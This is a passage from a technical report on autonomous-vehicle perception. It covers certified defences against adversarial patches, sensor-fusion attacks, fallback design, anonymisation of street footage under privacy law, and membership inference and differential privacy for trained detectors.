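| Accuracy on clean signs | 99.2% | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Accuracy under a patch attack | 76.6% | 74.6% | 85.7% |
| Certified accuracy | none | 4.8% | 60.0% |

With ordinary training, the guarantee covered almost nothing, because one square can hide the digits in the middle of a speed-limit sign and make 30, 50 and 80 look alike. Saxena and colleagues retrained the classifier on signs with two random squares blacked out, favouring squares near the centre. The 2.4-point loss in clean accuracy they report is relative to another defended classifier. Relative to a classifier with no defence, the loss is 5.5 points.

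The patches in the middle row were designed against the classifier without its defence. An attacker who planned for the masking would leave accuracy between 60.0%, the proven minimum, and 85.7%, the accuracy under the simpler attack. That is a wide range, but few other defences have any proven minimum.

The defence needs 36 runs of the classifier per sign when the answers agree, and each copy that disagrees adds 35 more. A small classifier could manage this. But the classifier only receives signs that a detector has found, so the guarantee does not cover a patch that hides the whole sign from the detector.

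*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) extended masking to object detectors. It draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it runs the detector twice, with a different side blacked out each time. An adversarial patch that doesn't touch a given line falls entirely on one side of it, so one of those two runs has no patch in it. The defence therefore doesn't require advance knowledge of the patch's size, shape or position.

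Each object may now have a dozen overlapping boxes. The software discards a box from a masked image if more than a set fraction τ of its area lies inside a box from the full image. It then groups the remaining boxes and merges each group into one box.

An attacker could try to exploit the discarding step by creating a box elsewhere that absorbs the good one, and the proof has to rule this out. Suppose a pedestrian occupies 100 units of area, a box from a masked image covers 80 units, 10 of them outside the pedestrian, and τ is 0.8. Any box that absorbs this one must cover more than 64 of its 80 units. At most 10 of the units it covers there lie outside the pedestrian, so the absorbing box still covers more than 54% of the pedestrian.

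If an attacker uses only one patch, from a stated set of sizes and positions, the output always contains a box for each certified object that has the right class and covers at least a stated share of the object. The box may fit poorly, and its distance may be wrong. The proof doesn't limit false detections.

On three datasets, including KITTI, Xiang and colleagues certified two to six times as many objects as the only earlier method, while lowering ordinary performance by about 1%. The earlier method certified only about 30% of objects on one dataset and 10% on another, even when the patch covered only 1% of the image and was far from the object.

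The larger drawback is time, because ten lines in each direction require 40 masked runs and one ordinary run. The small detector that Wu and colleagues ran at 66.9 frames per second would take about 0.6 seconds to complete them, and a vehicle at 35 mph travels almost 10 m in that time. That makes certified detection too slow to check every frame, though a vehicle could run it occasionally or on part of the image.

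### Comparing sensors and frames

A cross-sensor check needs two detectors that work separately. The software projects each lidar box into the camera image and looks there for a camera box of the same object. The vehicle then needs a rule for objects that only one sensor reports.

Suppose each of two detectors misses 5% of pedestrians and reports a pedestrian who isn't there in 1% of scenes, independently of the other. If the vehicle responds to a report from either detector, it misses only 0.25% of pedestrians but responds to a false report in about 2% of scenes. If it responds only when both agree, false responses fall to 0.01% of scenes, but misses rise to almost 10%.

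The choice also determines how many sensors an attacker has to deceive. If the vehicle accepts a report from either sensor, the attacker must deceive both to hide a pedestrian but only one to fake a pedestrian. Requiring the sensors to agree reverses this. For objects directly ahead, accepting either report is usually safer, but the vehicle then has to handle more false alarms.

The software can also compare detections over time. A car that was 30 m ahead in the last frame can't be missing from this one unless something has hidden it, so the software can keep the car in its map of the surroundings and slow the vehicle. The trackers described earlier already do a simple version of this, which helps against intermittent attacks. It does little when the detector has never found the object, because the software has no earlier detection to compare with.

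### Three layers and a shared cause

Adding layers reduces risk greatly only if the layers fail independently. Suppose an attack gets past each of three layers 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, it gets past all three 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that 30% of each layer's misses come from one cause that defeats all three layers. That cause is present in 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% of attacks, all of which succeed. Each layer also misses another 7% of attacks for independent reasons, and all three do so at once in 0.07³ = 0.03% of attacks. In total about 3% of attacks get through, 30 times as many as before.

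| Layers | Each layer misses | Share of misses with a common cause | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | none | 0.1% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 10% | 30% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 10% | 30% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |

A fourth layer with the same weakness adds almost nothing. Halving every layer's miss rate halves the total, and cutting the share of misses the layers have in common from 30% to 10% reduces it further. A team with time for one more improvement should therefore look for weaknesses its layers share before adding another layer.

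A detector and the model that checks it may fail together because they share a camera image or because both contain the same public pretrained network. An error in the calibration that aligns lidar with camera is another common cause of failure, since it makes every comparison between the two sensors unreliable.

The 30% is only an illustration, and the calculation treats an attack as a random event, whereas real attackers look for cases in which all the layers fail. The common share for a particular attack could be 5% or 80%, and it has to be measured by experiment. Researchers have tested this most in sensor fusion.

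### One object against several sensors

Camera and lidar seem good candidates for independent layers because they work on such different principles. Khan and colleagues found that 16 of the 48 attack studies they reviewed recommended sensor fusion as a defence, often without evidence that it would stop the attack in question. Only seven studies attacked fusion itself.

Several attacks have succeeded against fusion models. Li and colleagues list 3D-printed objects from 2021 that evaded every camera-lidar fusion detector in the test, and a 2024 object that worked against camera, lidar and radar together. They also list a 2022 attack that injected false lidar points and deceived eight perception algorithms. According to Gupta and Passerone, five of the eight were fusion models of three types.

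The 2022 frustum attack exploits the camera's poor measurement of distance. The attacker adds false lidar points along the line of sight to a real car. The camera also detects a car in that direction, so a check for disagreement between the sensors finds nothing, and the fused result puts the car at the wrong distance.

Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *AdvMTO*. They designed a traffic cone whose colours and shape make detectors miss it, moving parts of its surface by at most 10 cm. They then used software to insert the cone into the camera images and the current and earlier lidar data of nuScenes recordings. The table shows the average confidence that two fusion detectors gave the cone. A confidence of 0.3 or more counted as a detection.

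| Data showing the altered cone | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary cone) | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Camera only | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Lidar only | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Camera and lidar | 0.18 | 0.02 |

If the sensors were independent layers, the detectors would still have found the cone from the intact lidar data when only the camera image changed. BEVFusion did, on average, but DeepInteraction's confidence fell to 0.05. Both detectors merge the two sensors' features inside one network, so there is no separate lidar detector to correct a camera error. For this object, DeepInteraction relies mainly on the camera and BEVFusion mainly on lidar, and an attacker needs to know only which sensor the detector relies on.

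Using past frames also gave limited protection. BEVFormer, a camera-only detector, keeps a memory of earlier frames. When those frames showed an ordinary cone and only the current frame showed the altered cone, the attack succeeded in 71.3% of placements. When the earlier frames also showed the altered cone, as they would on a real road, the attack succeeded in 85.6%.

This is strong evidence that one object can defeat camera, lidar and memory together, but weaker evidence of danger on the road. Cui and colleagues designed a separate cone for each detector with full knowledge of its weights, and nobody has built one. They varied the distance only between 5 and 10 m. At 10 m BEVFormer's average confidence was back to 0.60, so a vehicle using it would probably detect the cone before it had to brake. The two fusion detectors still missed the cone on average at that distance.

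Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, tried the opposite attack, making both sensors report an object that isn't there. They inserted images of pedestrians or cars into 400 KITTI scenes, along with matching clusters of lidar points 20 to 40 m ahead. The detector accepted 342 of the phantoms, or 85.5%, with an average confidence of 0.75 for cars and 0.56 for pedestrians.

That figure is less informative than it looks because the inserted data closely imitated real objects, which a good detector should accept. The camera image may also have contributed little, since the detector was based on PointPillars, a network designed for lidar, and the study has no comparison with false lidar points alone. The study shows that sensors can agree on an object that doesn't exist, but not how hard that agreement is to fake.

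### Weak defences in combination

Layers of the same kind have a worse record. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong*, tested three combined defences for image classifiers. Two were made of parts designed to work together, and the third combined three separate attack detectors. An attacker who knew about the defences beat all three with small changes to the images.

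To attack several defences at once, the attacker writes one loss that combines the model's error with each defence's alarm score, then searches for a change that makes the error large and keeps every alarm score low. Each extra defence adds a condition, and the search fails only if the conditions conflict. For example, a patch can easily be both smooth enough to pass one filter and low enough in contrast to pass another.

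Later work has qualified this but not overturned it. Complex or randomised defences held up better than most in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, and certified defences now provide a proven minimum level of robustness within their limits. A combination protects better when its parts rely on different physical facts, because the attacker must then meet conditions that may conflict.

Defenders of layering reply that it still makes attacks harder, and for some layers this is clearly right. Almost anyone can print a sticker, but very few people could fake an object for both camera and lidar. For that attack, Khan and Hasan assume an attacker who stands within sight of the vehicle with an infrared projector and a device for injecting lidar signals. The two signals must match to within tens of milliseconds and follow the vehicle as it moves. Khan and colleagues add that car cameras filter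 out most infrared light, so the projector needs much more power.

The argument is weaker when a layer only makes an attack harder to design. Changing the cone's colours alone hid it from BEVFusion in 22.9% of placements, and changing its shape as well raised this to 80.7%. The extra work is mostly computation, which an attacker does once and can then share as a file, so others could make copies for any number of junctions. A layer that forces an attacker to bring special equipment to every attack therefore deserves more credit than one that adds a few days of computing.

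### Fallback and the price of false alarms

A fallback is the safe behaviour a vehicle switches to when its perception appears unreliable. Without one, a detector's alarm does not change how the vehicle drives. Sahu and colleagues suggest switching to a backup controller that could, for instance, park the vehicle, but they leave this to future work.

The mildest fallback is to slow down. Slowing from 35 to 25 mph halves the braking distance, and in the stop-sign simulations that reduction was enough to defeat the redesigned YOLO v5 patch.

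A harder fallback is to pull over or stop. Finding a safe place to stop takes perception, so a vehicle must use lidar, radar or a stored map when its camera data may be unreliable. If the fallback depends on the same cameras as the detector that triggered it, one problem with those cameras can make both fail.

How often the vehicle triggers its fallback unnecessarily depends on the frame rate. At 10 frames a second, it processes 36,000 frames an hour. A detector with one false alarm per 100,000 frames, which is an excellent rate, raises one about every three hours. Three such detectors, any of which can trigger the fallback, raise about one an hour. Across 1,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day, that is more than 10,000 false alarms a day. Real attacks will be far rarer, so almost every alarm will be false.

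The team could require two of the three detectors to agree. If their errors are independent, false alarms fall to about one in 90,000 hours, but the share of attacks that get through rises from 0.1% to 2.8%. False alarms can also share a cause, however. If 30% of each detector's false alarms come from one cause, such as low sun on a wet road, two or more detectors will raise a false alarm together about once every nine hours.

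Needless braking can cause a crash. Suppose the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard. The gap between the vehicles shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by 1.5 seconds, which is 23 m for a full stop from 35 mph and 7 m for a slowdown to 25 mph. A driver following one second behind has a gap of about 16 m, so only the full stop ends in a collision. Frequent stops also make a vehicle less useful. Interfuser, which has a built-in safety controller, held up better than Transfuser under most of the attacks, but with no attack at all it stopped so often that it ran out of time after 74% of its route.

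An attacker can also exploit the fallback. Gupta and Passerone describe attacks in which fake pedestrians on electronic displays make vehicles brake hard. If a vehicle stops whenever its attack detector raises an alarm, a simpler attack is possible. Any poster that looks enough like an adversarial patch to trigger the detector will stop the vehicle, even if it would not deceive the perception model.

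These considerations favour a staged fallback, in which the vehicle slows gently after one alarm and stops only when independent evidence confirms it. The stages need very different amounts of testing. A team might tolerate one needless slowdown an hour, which a few hours of recorded driving would be enough to check. If it allows one needless emergency stop in 10,000 hours, the 3/n rule means it needs about 30,000 hours of driving with no needless stops. By comparison, the AD² test used 1,780 clean frames, which a vehicle processes in three minutes.

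## Anonymising street recordings and what it does to accuracy

A team that drives 30,000 hours to test an emergency stop also records the faces and number plates of everyone along the route, and the houses they come out of. Anonymising the footage protects these people rather than the vehicle, and training on the altered images may make the perception model worse at finding pedestrians.

### Privacy law on street footage

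In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, including recognisable faces and number plates, which can be traced to a car's registered keeper. A company can rely on a legitimate interest, such as making a vehicle safer, instead of getting consent from everyone it films, provided people's rights don't outweigh that interest. It must still collect no more than it needs, secure the footage and delete it when it is no longer needed for that purpose. If it films public places systematically and on a large scale, it must also assess the risks beforehand.

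The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, issued guidelines on connected vehicles in 2021. It advises manufacturers to process data inside the vehicle where possible and to anonymise or pseudonymise what leaves it. This advice is of limited use for street recordings because the guidelines mainly concern drivers and passengers and leave the filming of public places to each country's own law.

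Data is anonymous if nobody can identify a person in it by any means they are reasonably likely to use, and the GDPR doesn't apply to it. Pseudonymised data hides people's identities, but someone with extra information can restore them. If a company blurs the faces in a copy of its footage and keeps the originals, it can match any blurred frame to its original by file name, so the copy is still personal data in the company's hands.

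The same copy may be anonymous for someone else. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft released for public consultation in July, apply this test to each holder separately. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's summary, traces the test to a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice. A university that receives the blurred copy for its own research might therefore hold anonymous data, but a labelling firm working on the company's instructions would not, because the draft treats such contractors like the company itself. According to Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation* (2026), another law firm's note, the remaining risk of identification must be insignificant but need not be zero, and holders should reassess it from time to time. Reassessment matters for footage that a company keeps for years because face recognition keeps improving.

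The GDPR may also change. In October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on a package of amendments. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council would keep the definition of personal data and add an article on when pseudonymised data falls under the GDPR. But according to the campaign group noyb, the source for The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the new article would put many pseudonyms outside the law, and another would presume that companies training AI have an overriding legitimate interest. The European Parliament had not adopted a position by then, so a team launching in December 2026 has to follow the existing GDPR.

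China's automotive data security provisions, which took effect in October 2021, are more specific. If a company has to record people outside the vehicle for driving safety and can't get their consent, it must anonymise the footage before sending it out of the vehicle, for example by deleting images that identify people or reducing their faces to outlines. The provisions also class video of the vehicle's surroundings that shows faces or number plates as "important data", which the company must store in China and may export only after a security assessment.

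In the United States, the rules vary by state. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires written consent before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, and people can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the company broke the law recklessly or on purpose. The act excludes photographs, so it probably doesn't cover ordinary street video. It may cover running face recognition on that video, which would be a problem for a team that wants to use face recognition to check its blurring.

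Whether a model trained on the footage is itself personal data is a separate question.

### Blurring, masking and generated replacement

Anonymisation software first finds each face, plate or body, and anything it misses stays in the footage. It then alters each region it finds in one of three ways. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Masking paints the region a single colour. Generated replacement uses a neural network to fill the region with an invented face or body that fits the surroundings. Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023) point out in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?* that generated replacement protects privacy about as well as masking if the network never receives the region's original pixels.

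Stronger blurring makes faces much harder to re-identify. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (Buettner, Azer and Flohr, 2026) tested how often a face-recognition network could match an anonymised face to its own original within a set of original faces. With a light blur, whose spread was 4% of the width of the face crop, the network matched 49.8% of faces in one set of driving images and 57.0% in another. With a spread of 30% of the head's longer side, it matched 4.0% and 3.3%.

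A natural-looking replacement face can also leave a person recognisable. In the same test, the network matched 64.9% and 78.5% of faces treated with LDFA, an earlier replacement method. LDFA's detector had missed some faces, but the network still matched 57.8% and 75.5% of the faces LDFA did replace. LDFA alters only the area its face detector marks, whereas Buettner and colleagues' method replaces the whole head.

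### Training on anonymised pedestrians

To measure the effect on accuracy, Hukkelås and Lindseth anonymised the training images of two driving datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100K, and trained Mask R-CNN, a network that outlines each object, on the result. They then tested the network on unaltered images, which is the right test because a vehicle's cameras will see real people. The table gives the AP for people, averaged over three training runs.

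| People in the training images | Cityscapes | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 35.0 | 32.0 |
| Faces blurred | 34.9 | 31.7 |
| Faces masked | 34.9 | 31.4 |
| Faces generated | 35.0 | 31.6 |
| Bodies blurred | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Bodies masked | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Bodies generated | 20.3 | 12.8 |

Altering faces made almost no difference, but blurring whole bodies destroyed the network's ability to find pedestrians. It had probably learned to recognise people as blurred patches, and then had to detect sharp ones. On Cityscapes, blurring bodies cut AP across all eight classes from 36.7 to 31.4, which might look tolerable to someone who didn't check the pedestrian figure.

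The finding that face blurring is harmless is weak evidence that networks can cope with blurred faces, because the training images contained few of them. The face detector found 687 faces among 9,954 people in BDD100K (7%) and 4,456 among 17,919 in Cityscapes (25%). Most people in street scenes appear small, and many are not facing the camera. A camera with 3,848 pixels across a 120-degree view has about 32 pixels per degree. At 40 m, a face 16 cm wide covers about 7 pixels, while a whole adult is nearly 80 pixels tall, so most of the person is still visible to a detector after the face is blurred.

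Replacing people with generated bodies hurt accuracy less than blurring them, but the score still fell by 14.7 points on Cityscapes and 19.2 on BDD100K. The generator needs the positions of a person's joints, and the software that locates them failed on 14.5% of people in BDD100K, compared with 4.2% in Cityscapes. The generator also works at a fixed size of 288 × 160 pixels and makes unnatural figures when the real person is much smaller. Leaving bodies with an area under 32 × 32 pixels unaltered raised the score on BDD100K from 12.8 to 19.9. This is a sensible compromise because such small figures are the hardest to recognise.

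Anonymising people can also reduce accuracy on other classes. When Hukkelås and Lindseth trained a network on every class except people, full-body anonymisation didn't affect accuracy on cars, buses, trucks, trains or motorcycles, but it reduced accuracy on riders and bicycles, probably because they overlap with people in the images.

### Reading a pedestrian's posture

A driving system also needs to judge what pedestrians will do next, and a head turned towards the road is a useful clue. Estimating posture means locating points such as the eyes, shoulders and knees. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, blurring faces in the training images cut average precision for these points from 65.2 to 53.5, and masking faces cut it to 52.0. Replacing them with generated faces cut it only to 60.6.

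People in COCO are closer to the camera and often face it, and the software found faces on 64% of them. Blurring faces also lowered the score for ordinary detection of people from 55.7 to 50.3, so the loss wasn't limited to points on the face. Hukkelås and Lindseth suspect that the network learned to treat the blur as a sign of a person.

COCO is a poor match for a whole road scene but a better one for a pedestrian standing at the kerb a few metres ahead. When most pedestrians in a dataset are distant, average accuracy can hide a loss on those who are close and appear large in the image. A team that blurs faces should therefore report pedestrian accuracy by distance, as it should after adversarial training.

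### Later results

In the largest test on driving data, blurring faces and plates did not measurably reduce accuracy in ordinary detection. Zenseact, a Swedish developer of driving software, recorded 100,000 street scenes in 14 European countries and published each image in two versions, one with blurred faces and plates and one with generated replacements. In *Zenseact Open Dataset*, Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues (2023) trained two detectors, YOLOv7 and Faster R-CNN, on each version and on the originals, and tested them all on original images. YOLOv7 scored an AP of 33.62 when trained on the originals, 33.67 with blurring and 33.74 with replacement, differences no larger than the variation between training runs. Faster R-CNN showed the same pattern. They didn't test other tasks, such as reading posture.

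Weiss, Bonenberger and Schneider (2025), in *Computer Vision with Anonymized Data*, trained YOLOv10 detectors on COCO images with generated bodies and tested them on images of real people. AP for people fell from 51.8 to 44.1 with the largest model and from 39.6 to 28.7 with the smallest. These losses are smaller than the fall from 55.7 to 24.0 that Hukkelås and Lindseth had measured on COCO.

The two experiments used different networks, but part of the gap probably comes from incomplete anonymisation. Hukkelås and Lindseth used the dataset's own labels to find people, whereas Weiss and colleagues relied on automatic detection and suspect that it missed some small or partly visible people. Any people left unaltered would have helped the detector learn.

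Weiss and colleagues also tested the models on anonymised images, where the largest one scored 49.6. A team that anonymised both its training and test sets would have measured a loss of 2.2 points instead of 7.7.

Replacing a body can also erase what the person is wearing or carrying. A detector trained on ordinary images scored 31.4 on neckties in the original test photographs and 1.3 after the software replaced the bodies. In street recordings, the same process could erase a white cane, which indicates that a pedestrian may be blind or have low vision.

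Ertan, Sahu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Anonymization*, removed people from COCO images and filled the gaps with generated background. Detectors trained on the result kept 87.5% of their original AP, compared with 74.2% when the researchers discarded every image containing a person. Removing people may suit a model that reads signs or lane markings, but a network can't learn to find pedestrians from images without them.

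### What current anonymisers miss

In November 2026, Buettner and colleagues published FM-Anonymize, which combines existing general-purpose models instead of training a new detector. One model finds people, faces and vehicles from text prompts, then searches an enlarged picture of each vehicle for plates and occupants. Another estimates each person's 3D body shape and the direction of the head. The software blurs the head if the face could be visible, leaves it alone if only the back shows, and paints plates white.

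The researchers compared it with other free tools at their default settings on PP4AV, a public set of 3,203 driving images. They counted a face or plate as protected if the software covered at least 80% of it.

| Software | Faces protected | Blurs where there was no face | Plates protected | Fills where there was no plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM-Anonymize | 97.8% | 6,439 | 95.5% | 7,333 |
| UrbanAnonymizer | 82.1% | 46,097 | 87.9% | 1,028 |
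| deface | 15.9% | 5,040 | not covered | not covered |
| EgoBlur | 1.7% | 110 | 13.0% | 16 |

The table understates how well deface protects faces, because the labelled boxes in PP4AV surround the whole head and deface often covered too little of it. On the researchers' own recordings, where the boxes fit the face, deface protected 96.6% and FM-Anonymize 97.1%. UrbanAnonymizer covered many more areas that contained no face. Needless blurs matter little to a privacy officer, but thousands of them remove detail from images that the perception team wants to use.

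FM-Anonymize still missed 80 faces and 351 plates in PP4AV. At that rate, a million frames would contain about 25,000 unprotected faces and 110,000 unprotected plates. Most of the missed faces do little harm, since 58 of the 80 were less than 8 pixels wide. The software skips faces that small by default because people can't recognise strangers from so few pixels.

The plates are a bigger worry, because a car stays in view for many frames and one legible frame identifies it in all the others. If the software protects a plate 95.5% of the time and misses are independent, the chance that it exposes the plate at least once in 20 frames is 1 − 0.955²⁰, or about 60%. Misses probably cluster on the same difficult plates, so the true share of exposed cars is likely to be lower. FM-Anonymize looks for plates in each frame separately, and the researchers plan to add tracking between frames, which should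 help.

FM-Anonymize is also slow. It takes about 3 seconds per frame on a high-end desktop graphics card, so an hour of video from one camera running at 12 frames per second takes about 36 hours, and 30,000 hours of driving would take more than a million hours per camera. China's rules require footage to be blurred inside the vehicle, and FM-Anonymize is far too slow for that, so a team recording there needs a faster and probably less thorough detector.

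An optional step, which adds 4 seconds per frame, replaces blurred heads with generated ones that face the same direction. The researchers compared a posture network's output on anonymised images with its output on the originals. Agreement, measured as AP, rose from 54.1 with blurring to 79.6 with generated heads on their own recordings, and from 39.9 to 68.3 on PP4AV. They didn't train a network on the generated heads, so these figures measure how much posture information survives in the images, not how well a model would learn from them.

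Generated heads were slightly easier to match to the originals than blurred ones, with match rates of 6.2% and 6.4% compared with 4.0% and 3.3%. On PP4AV, 20 of the 37 successful matches with blurring were faces that the software had missed, which suggests that better detection would improve privacy more than a stronger blur. The researchers attacked with a standard face recogniser and didn't test one trained to undo blurring, so the low match rates may understate the risk, just as robust accuracy may be overstated when the attacker doesn't adapt.

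### Recognising people without their faces

Street footage often isn't sharp enough for face recognition. When Buettner and colleagues tried to match unaltered faces to crops of the same people five frames later, the recogniser succeeded only 18.6% of the time. Someone who wants to identify a pedestrian may do better with other clues.

Hukkelås and Lindseth cite studies that identified people from their gait, clothing and body appearance, and they do not claim that the methods they tested guarantee privacy. Face blurring leaves all these clues visible. A neighbour who sees a blurred figure in a familiar yellow coat leaving a particular house at 8 a.m. could recognise the person.

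The background of a street image can reveal where it was taken. *PPEDCRF* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who takes a dashcam frame without GPS data and compares its buildings and road layout with a large collection of street-view images whose locations are known. The proposed defence adds noise to the parts of the scene that reveal the location and leaves the foreground mostly unchanged. A perception model may need some of the altered parts, such as road signs. Many driving datasets include location data, which makes the attack unnecessary. Zenseact publishes satellite positions accurate to about a centimetre with its blurred images, because engineers need the positions to train models that predict the vehicle's path.

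Blurring faces and plates is a good way to reduce harm, but it is weak grounds for calling footage anonymous, particularly when the footage comes with exact times and places. It is safer to assume that blurred street video is still personal data, with all the duties that follow. A team that wants to argue otherwise should first try to identify people in the video using everything a recipient would have, including its timing and position data.

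### Keeping the originals or destroying them

A company that keeps its raw footage can label new details later, such as where pedestrians were looking, and can run a better anonymiser over the footage when one appears. The raw footage could also leak. Encryption and access logs reduce the danger from outsiders, but staff who label and review footage have to see it. Weiss and colleagues mention Tesla employees who shared sensitive recordings from customers' cars.

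Destroying the originals removes that danger and makes it easier to argue that the remaining copy is anonymous, since nobody can match the blurred frames to sharp ones. But it can't be undone, so if the company later needs unblurred footage to predict whether pedestrians will step into the road, it will have to record the streets again.

Judging by accuracy, the best approach depends on the task. Zenseact measured no loss in detecting vehicles and pedestrians after blurring faces and plates, so a team training a detector can blur them and delete the originals after a short period for checking the labels. Every method tested so far for replacing whole bodies is a bad choice for training a pedestrian detector. For posture and gaze, the team could replace real heads with generated ones or keep a small set of raw recordings under strict access controls. It could also film consenting volunteers,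 but a few dozen won't vary in appearance and movement as much as a city's pedestrians, and any of them can withdraw consent later.

If the team can justify keeping only one set of raw recordings, it should be the test set. The vehicle will meet people with real faces and bodies, and the YOLOv10 results show how much accuracy loss an anonymised test set can hide.

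## Differential privacy: limiting what the trained model reveals

Blurring or deleting street footage protects the recordings, but the perception model has already learned from them, and every vehicle will soon carry a copy of the model. An attacker who can't get the footage may still learn something about it from the model.

### How membership inference works on a detector

Models usually perform better on the images they learned from than on new ones, and membership inference uses that difference. Park and Kang (2020), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Object Detection Models*, built the first such attack on object detectors. It works like this:

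1. The attacker gathers images similar to the target's training data, trains a stand-in detector on some of them and sets the rest aside.
2. The attacker runs the stand-in on both groups with its duplicate filter switched off and its confidence threshold lowered to 0.01, so that it returns nearly all its candidate boxes.
3. Software draws each image's candidates on a blank canvas as squares of equal size, brighter where the confidence is higher. The candidates tend to bunch together on training images and scatter on new ones.
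4. An image classifier learns to distinguish the two kinds of drawing.
5. The attacker runs the real detector on the image in question, draws its candidates in the same way and gives the drawing to the classifier.

On everyday photographs, the attack on a detector called SSD was right 71% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The attack did better when the detector had memorised more. When the researchers varied the training images only by mirroring them, SSD scored an mAP of 92.3 on the training images and 59.3 on new ones, and the attack was right 90% of the time.

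The attack was also right 71% of the time on a small pedestrian dataset, but 68% of those images came from the training set, so answering "yes" for every image would have been right almost as often.

An attack's average accuracy is a poor measure of the danger. If few of the attacker's photographs were in the training set, most of those the attack flags will be false alarms, as with the backdoor scanners. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the hit rate, the share of training images that an attack finds, when the attack wrongly flags only 0.1% of other images.

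An attacker can learn little from a sealed vehicle, because the attack needs the raw candidate boxes and their scores, which the software filters before anything reaches the dashboard. Someone holding a photograph in front of the cameras would see a few icons at most. Anyone with the weights can remove the filter, so the realistic attackers are people who have stolen the model and partners who received it legitimately.

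The attacker must also already have the photograph. Membership in a hospital's dataset can reveal that someone was a patient, but membership in a set of street footage reveals only that the company used a picture the attacker can already see. That could still be useful to someone with a complaint, and Park and Kang suggest using the attack to check whether a company collected its data illegally. Membership inference is also a good general gauge of leakage because, as Dodd and colleagues note, its success bounds the success of other attacks on the training data.

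### When a trained model counts as anonymous

According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from it and that someone could obtain such data by querying it, intentionally or not. The law firm William Fry reads the first condition as covering membership inference and attacks that reconstruct training data.

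The company has to document its case. The opinion suggests several kinds of evidence, including limits on the personal data collected, steps to make people less identifiable and tests against current attacks. A team that blurs its footage and audits its model for leakage would therefore have some of this evidence to show a regulator.

Whether the model is anonymous matters most if the company broke the law when it collected the footage. If the model still contains personal data, the breach may also make it unlawful to use the model. If the company can show that the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the breach should not affect the model's later use. A carmaker that buys a model containing personal data is expected to check whether the supplier developed it lawfully.

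The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, open for comment until 30 October 2026, add a more detailed test for data in general. Data that meets all three criteria (No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference) is safely anonymous, and data that fails any of them needs further analysis. The draft defines a record as all the values in the data, including images, that are known to relate to the same individual. Differential privacy also protects one record at a time, but engineers usually define a record as a single image, which gives a much weaker guarantee.

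### One step of private training

Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of each outcome. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, let M be the training procedure, and let S be any set of models it might produce. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such D, D′ and S,

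Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ.

The privacy budget is ε (epsilon). When it is close to 0, the company would have been about as likely to get the same model without the record. δ (delta) is a small allowance for breaking that limit. It should be well below 1/n, where n is the number of records, because a procedure that published one image picked at random from n would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

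The usual method is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training. Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, write out one step:

1. Pick a random batch of training images.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each image. This is a long list of numbers, one per weight, that describes how to change the weights to reduce the error on that image.
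3. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a limit C, scale it down to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise to every number in the sum, with a standard deviation of σ × C, and divide by the batch size.
5. Update the weights with the result.

A privacy accountant, a program that tracks the total cost of all the steps, chooses σ so that training ends within the budget.

Clipping ensures that no image can move the weights by more than a known amount, and the noise hides a movement of that size. In a network with 25 million weights and σ = 1, the noise has a length of about 5,000 × C, because its length grows with the square root of the number of weights. By comparison, the clipped gradients of 200 images add up to at most 200 × C. Much of the noise cancels over many steps because it points in a different direction each time, but the network still learns less from each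 image.

Random batches reduce the privacy loss because most steps don't use a given image. If a step has a privacy loss of ε′ for an image in the batch, and each image has a probability γ of being in the batch, the loss falls to ln(1 + γ(e^ε′ − 1)). With 200 images drawn from the 2,975 in the Cityscapes training set, γ is 0.067, and a step with ε′ = 1 has a loss of 0.11. A hundred passes through the data take about 1,500 steps. Adding their losses would give about 160, but modern accounting methods give a tighter total.

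### What the guarantee is worth

Take S to be the set of models on which an attacker's test answers "yes, this image was in the training data". The definition then limits the hit rate:

hit rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1% and with δ close to zero, a budget of ε = 1 limits the attacker's true-positive rate to 2.72 × 0.1%, or 0.27%, about 2.7 times what random guessing would achieve. At ε = 8, e^ε is 2,981 and the limit is 298%, which is no constraint because the rate cannot exceed 100%. Swapping the two datasets in the definition gives a second limit, but at ε = 8 it is 99.97%, which is hardly better.

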